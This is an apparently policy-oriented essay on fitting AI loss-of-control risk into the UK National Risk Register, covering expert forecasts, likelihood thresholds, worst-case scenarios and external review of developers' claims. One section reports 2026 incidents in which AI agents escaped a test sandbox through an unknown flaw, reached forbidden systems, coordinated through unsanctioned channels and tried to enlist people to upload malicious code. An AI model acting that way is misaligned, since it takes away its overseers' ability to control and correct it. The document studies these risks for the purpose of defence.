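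Officials use the chronic label because, according to the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), ordinary estimates of probability and impact work less well for enduring problems. They assess these problems through a separate process that explores possible futures and how systems interact. That process suits AI's effect on employment, but not an incident in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) disable hospital networks. Such an incident would be a discrete event needing an emergency response, which is how the government defines an acute risk.

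The government treats climate change as a chronic risk but still has acute entries for floods and heatwaves, which could be a model for AI. The UK government's guide to the 2026 register extends this approach by requiring each department to show how chronic risks, including AI, affect the acute risks it owns. This should work well for a cyber attack, but it can work for loss of control only if the register has an acute entry for a department to own.

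### What probabilities do experts give?

The 2014 chapter reported a 2012 survey in which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and what the consequences would be. The 29 who replied gave an 8% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, which Müller and Bostrom equated with existential catastrophe. Beckstead and Ord attributed this figure to the median respondent. However, the percentages for the five possible outcomes add up to exactly 100, which is always true of averages but usually not of medians, so 8% is probably an average that a few very worried people could have raised.

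Two later exercises were much larger. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which 80 experts in various fields and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, debated with one another and could revise their answers. Participants forecast the likelihood of a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

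| Exercise | Who answered | Outcome | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012 | 29 AI researchers | Existential catastrophe, once human-level AI exists | 8% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | AI researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | 5% or 10% (medians), depending on the wording |
| Karger and colleagues, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.1% (median) |
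| Karger and colleagues, 2022 | AI experts | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% (median) |

Estimates also varied widely within groups. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. More troubling, the answers changed with the wording. The median estimate was 5% for AI causing extinction or disempowerment, but 10% for this happening because people could not control AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to occur, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, but a gap in that direction suggests that many had no settled estimate and produced one on the spot.

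Beckstead and Ord gave four reasons not to take the 2012 figures at face value: AI researchers are experts in building systems, not in forecasting their effects on society; predictions about AI have a mixed record; the figures measure personal confidence; and 71 of the 100 researchers did not reply. The first three reasons also apply to the larger exercises.

A February 2009 meeting of about 20 leading researchers, held under the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, did not settle the matter either. The group that discussed radical outcomes was sceptical that people would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale. Beckstead and Ord objected that the researchers had invited nobody who was worried about this and had not explained their scepticism. The meeting would have been better if it had followed the Blackett panel's advice to mix disciplines, and if the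 experts had written down their reasons so that later readers could check which reasons still held.

### Does skill at short-run forecasts carry over?

Cooke's model weights experts by their accuracy on seed questions, which have known answers and come from the field being assessed. There are plenty of such questions about AI. For example, the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, found that the length of cyber tasks the models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, the minister for AI told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). An analyst could have asked a panel in 2024 to predict this doubling time and scored the answers in 2026.

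The 2022 tournament included questions of this kind. On average, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. The experts were closer, but both groups had thought it very unlikely. One question is far too few to decide how much weight to give each group's forecasts, but the error matters because someone who expects slow AI progress will also expect any danger to arrive late.

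For loss of control to become a catastrophe, AI systems must be capable of causing one, they must act against their operators' intentions, safeguards must fail, and people must be unable to recover. Seed questions can test experts' forecasts of capability quite well, and their forecasts of safeguards to some extent, for example by asking how often testers will get past a monitoring system. They cannot test forecasts of whether humanity would recover, because no such catastrophe has happened. A panel could still weight experts by their performance where there are good seed questions and equally elsewhere, which would at least show where they disagree.

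### Would a risk without precedent pass the entry tests?

To enter the National Risk Assessment, a scenario had to have at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring in five years. The tournament's forecasts ran for about 78 years, so comparing them with this threshold means spreading the risk over time. If the chance is p by 2100 and the same every year, the chance in any five years is

1 − (1 − p)^(5/78)

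| Forecast by 2100 | Chance in five years | Compared with the threshold | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1% (superforecasters) | 0.14% | About 28 times higher | 1 |
| 12% (AI experts) | 0.82% | About 160 times higher | 2 |

Even the more sceptical group's estimate easily passes the test. The disagreement between the two groups seems enormous in debates about AI, but it would move the dot on the matrix by only one column. The risk probably varies from year to year because AI is changing quickly, and most people who worry about it would put more of the risk in the next few decades. The chance in the next five years could be lower than the table shows if dangerous systems are still some way off. But the superforecasters' estimate would fail the test only if it were nearly 30 times too high for that period.

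The evidence test is harder for AI risk to pass. When a suggested risk had too little evidence, officials put it on a list of risks under review, and a strict assessor could leave AI there indefinitely because no AI catastrophe has occurred. Hilton warned the Lords about this, arguing that a threshold forces assessors to exclude some risks on the basis of "extremely speculative estimates" of likelihood.

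However, the 2025 register includes other risks that lack precedent, such as nuclear miscalculation between other countries, although no two countries have ever fought a nuclear war. For malicious risks, assessors weigh the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, rather than counting past events. Officials could adapt this method for loss of control of AI by asking how often models act against instructions, what the models can do, and how well developers and essential services could stop them. The analogy with intent is loose, because a model can do harm while pursuing a task someone gave it, but testers can observe the behaviour without determining its cause.

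Officials also already publish risk assessments that are very uncertain. The 2026 register's new entry for a widespread digital outage gives a likelihood from 1% to above 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. An entry for loss of control of AI would not need to be any vaguer.

### What would the worst case leave out?

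The register's top impact score, 5, starts at 1,000 deaths, and each grade starts at about five times as many deaths as the one below. If officials extended the scale in the same steps, grade 8 would start at 125,000 deaths and grade 10 at about 3 million. A disaster that killed a tenth of the UK population, or roughly 7 million people, would then score 10. Because the scale currently stops at 5, such a disaster gets the same score as an attack that kills 1,001 people.

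Counting deaths may also miss what is distinctive about loss of control. If AI systems took over important decisions and people could not regain control of them, few people might die at first. Assessors score seven kinds of harm, including damage to essential services and to security, and consider how long the harm lasts, but they do not separately measure whether it can be reversed. Renn's scheme includes reversibility, and adding that criterion would be worth the extra work for this risk.

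A reasonable worst case creates a further difficulty, because officials discount highly unlikely variations before they write one. With floods, this removes a small part of the risk. With AI it could remove the catastrophe altogether and leave a scenario such as a two-week disruption to payments. Several scenarios would serve ministers better:

1. AI agents damage one organisation's systems before staff shut them down.
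2. AI agents spread through networks that hospitals, banks and power companies use, and the disruption lasts for weeks.
3. People permanently lose the ability to correct or switch off systems on which the country depends.

Emergency planners can prepare for the first two scenarios with backups, manual procedures and people trained to isolate networks. Almost none of these resources would help with the third, because recovery plans only work if people are still able to recover. Preventing it depends on what developers build and release, which is mostly a matter for regulation and international agreements. A register that ranks risks to guide emergency planning is therefore a poor tool for deciding how much to spend on the third scenario, though listing the scenario there would at least make clear which department is responsible for preventing it.

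### The 2026 escapes as near misses

In the summer of 2026, the AI Security Institute and two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, each reported that AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. Narayan summarised the incidents for Parliament on 7 September. In one, an agent used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. Some agents accessed real systems they were not supposed to reach. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through channels they were not meant to use. Some also tried to get people to act for them, for example by uploading malicious code to the internet.

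Narayan also gave reasons not to exaggerate the incidents. They all happened during testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately lowered, and the institute had given its agents internet access on purpose. Some test environments had faulty settings, and some tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. Testers had told some models that they were in a simulation, and these models continued to act as if that were true after reaching the real internet. Narayan thought that existing best practice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents.

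The escapes were near misses for a serious cyber incident. They are weaker evidence about a global catastrophe, because several more things would have had to go wrong. Some of the mitigating facts are more reassuring than others. Lowered safeguards make a test unrepresentative of ordinary use. But an agent that treats a real company's network as a simulation can damage it just as badly as one that does not, and faulty settings are common in computing.

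The review advised asking how well current plans would have worked if a near miss had become a disaster. Isolation had failed in at least one case, and the affected organisations had all met the security standards that applied to them. Investigators would therefore need to find out what stopped each incident. If staff noticed and intervened, the safeguard worked and others can copy it. If the agent finished its task or lacked the skill to go further, the protection will weaken as models improve. Treating the escapes as the worst that agents can do would repeat the health department's mistake with SARS.

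Near misses can sometimes improve an estimate of likelihood, but they add little here. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five escapes a year. If one in 10,000 led to catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe over five years would be about 1 in 400, which is 50 times the threshold for the assessment. If one in ten million did, the chance would be 1 in 400,000, which is below the threshold. Nobody has evidence to show which fraction is closer to the truth. The incidents are more useful for finding weak safeguards than for estimating the likelihood of catastrophe.

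The incidents have at least revived recommendation 6, on near misses, four years after ministers rejected compulsory reporting by companies that run essential services. On 12 October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that government would examine how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, and whether cyber security law should cover loss of control. In 2024, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents. Details of the government's plans are still to come, and the usefulness of any reporting system will depend heavily on whether reporting is compulsory. Developers chose to disclose the summer's incidents, but a voluntary system is most likely to miss incidents that would embarrass a company.

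### An outside review of a developer's risk claim

Officials write the assessments of most national risks and outsiders challenge them, but with advanced AI, the developers hold most of the evidence and write the first assessment. In its October 2026 announcement, the Cabinet Office said it would support the emerging field of AI verification, which checks developers' claims about how they have built, tested and assessed their systems.

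METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. It thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

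A review like this would provide the expert challenge the Blackett panel wanted, and ministers would learn more from it than from a verdict of "low". Two reviewers could agree that a risk is low, one because the safeguards are good and the other because the models are weak, and ministers should respond differently to each reason. Good safeguards may last for some time if the company maintains them, but each new model weakens the argument from limited capability, so the reviewers' agreement would need an early expiry date.

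In this case, access matters as much as expertise. An equally skilled person who read only the public report would probably rate the monitoring more highly. Earth scientists had the same problem before the ash crisis, because the risk assessment was classified. There is good reason to keep some details private, since a full account of how to evade monitoring could help people or AI systems do so. A reasonable compromise is for reviewers to see everything and state publicly whether the private evidence made them more or less worried. But a company that cooperates with one review can refuse the next, which is an argument for giving a public body the power to demand access.

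### An Italian flag for the same claim

An Italian flag diagram can show how much remains uncertain in such a case, with green for evidence supporting a proposition, red for evidence against it and white for what is unknown. One such proposition is that the invented developer's current models could not cause a catastrophe through misalignment. This is true if the models are not capable enough to cause one, or if alignment and safeguards would prevent one even if they were capable enough. The proportions below for these two protections are also invented, and assume fairly strong evidence for limited capability and weak evidence for the safeguards.

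| Proposition | Green | White | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models are not capable enough | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Alignment or safeguards would prevent it | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| At least one of these protections holds | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.01 |

The claim fails only if both protections fail. If they are independent, the chance of that is between 1% (0.05 × 0.20) and 24% (0.30 × 0.80). The upper figure is the highest chance consistent with the evidence that neither protection is in place. It is not the chance of a catastrophe, which would also need something to set it off.

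Suppose a later model is much more capable, so that the first row becomes 0.20 green, 0.50 white and 0.30 red, while nothing new is learned about the safeguards. The combined flag becomes 0.36 green, 0.58 white and 0.06 red, so more than half of it is now unknown. The assumption of independence is also optimistic, because a more capable model may be better at evading the monitoring.

The flag helps show which research to fund. If better testing moved 0.40 from white to green in the second row, the upper limit on the chance that both protections fail would drop from 24% to 12% for the current models and from 64% to 32% for the later one. Safeguards research therefore becomes more valuable as models improve, but it takes time, so developers and governments would need to begin it while the first row is still mostly green.

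### Objections to using these methods for AI

AI catastrophe has no base rate, so any probability assigned to it is a guess. Leaving AI off the matrix also involves a guess, that the risk does not belong beside the others. Assessors can reduce the guesswork by examining capability, behaviour and safeguards separately, because there is evidence on each. They cannot remove it, and researchers have not yet developed a standard method. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the assessment of loss-of-control risk as a subject that still needs work.

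A more practical problem is that AI may advance too quickly for the assessments to keep up. If the cyber tasks that models could complete doubled in length every five months, they became about 12 times longer in the 18 months between the public registers of January 2025 and July 2026. Officials now update the classified assessment more often than the public one, which helps, but any fixed timetable may be wrong for AI. They could instead agree in advance on events that trigger a new assessment, such as a model passing a particular test or an agent escaping from a secure environment. The Blackett review's advice on early warning supports this, since it asked departments to have firm procedures for acting on signs of danger.

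Many of the people who know most about AI work for companies that sell it. A company may play down a danger to avoid regulation, or emphasise it to make its products seem powerful or to burden smaller rivals with rules. Excluding these experts would lose too much knowledge, but officials can require them to declare their interests, compare their answers with those of academics and forecasters, and score everyone on the same seed questions. Scoring is not a complete defence, because a biased expert can answer the seed questions honestly and still slant their answer to the question that matters. Giving access to reviewers without a commercial interest is a better defence.

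People may also trust a figure such as 0.82% more than they should. It comes from a median of widely differing opinions and an assumption, almost certainly false, that the risk is the same every year. Hilton's remedy was to attach a rating of the evidence. The evidence here would rate "very low" on GRADE, the scale doctors use for medical evidence. Officials would not need a new system, because the register already gives each score a confidence rating and shows uncertainty as lines extending from the dot. However, a minister's briefing might include the dot without the lines.

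### Is AI catastrophe a low probability risk at all?

Some people object to calling an AI catastrophe a low-probability risk, because they think one is quite likely. Whether this view conflicts with the Blackett review depends partly on the period considered. A 10% chance over 20 years is about 0.5% a year if spread evenly, and the review was concerned with events that are unlikely in any given year. The chance over five years would be 2.6%, which scores 3 out of 5 for likelihood.

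The label "low probability" is wrong for someone who expects an even chance of AI catastrophe within ten years. That is nearly 7% a year and 29% over five years, which is in the register's highest likelihood band and above the range officials give for a pandemic. Methods for the extreme tail would then be irrelevant, and the label could do harm by leading ministers to think they can safely delay action. Officials should therefore assess the risk before labelling it, and should not choose a method based on the label.

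For some decisions the disagreement matters less than it appears to. The government has committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one on responding to incidents that involve AI agents. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an AI catastrophe would cost Britain £10 trillion and that the programmes reduced the chance of one over five years by a hundredth of its value. They would be worth the money if that chance was above

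£115 million ÷ (£10 trillion × 0.01) = 0.115%

The superforecasters' estimate of 0.14% is just above this figure, and the AI experts' estimate of 0.82% is well above it, so the two groups could both support the spending while disagreeing about the risk. A measure that cost £500 million for the same benefit would be worthwhile only if the chance was above 0.5%, so the AI experts would support it and the superforecasters would not.
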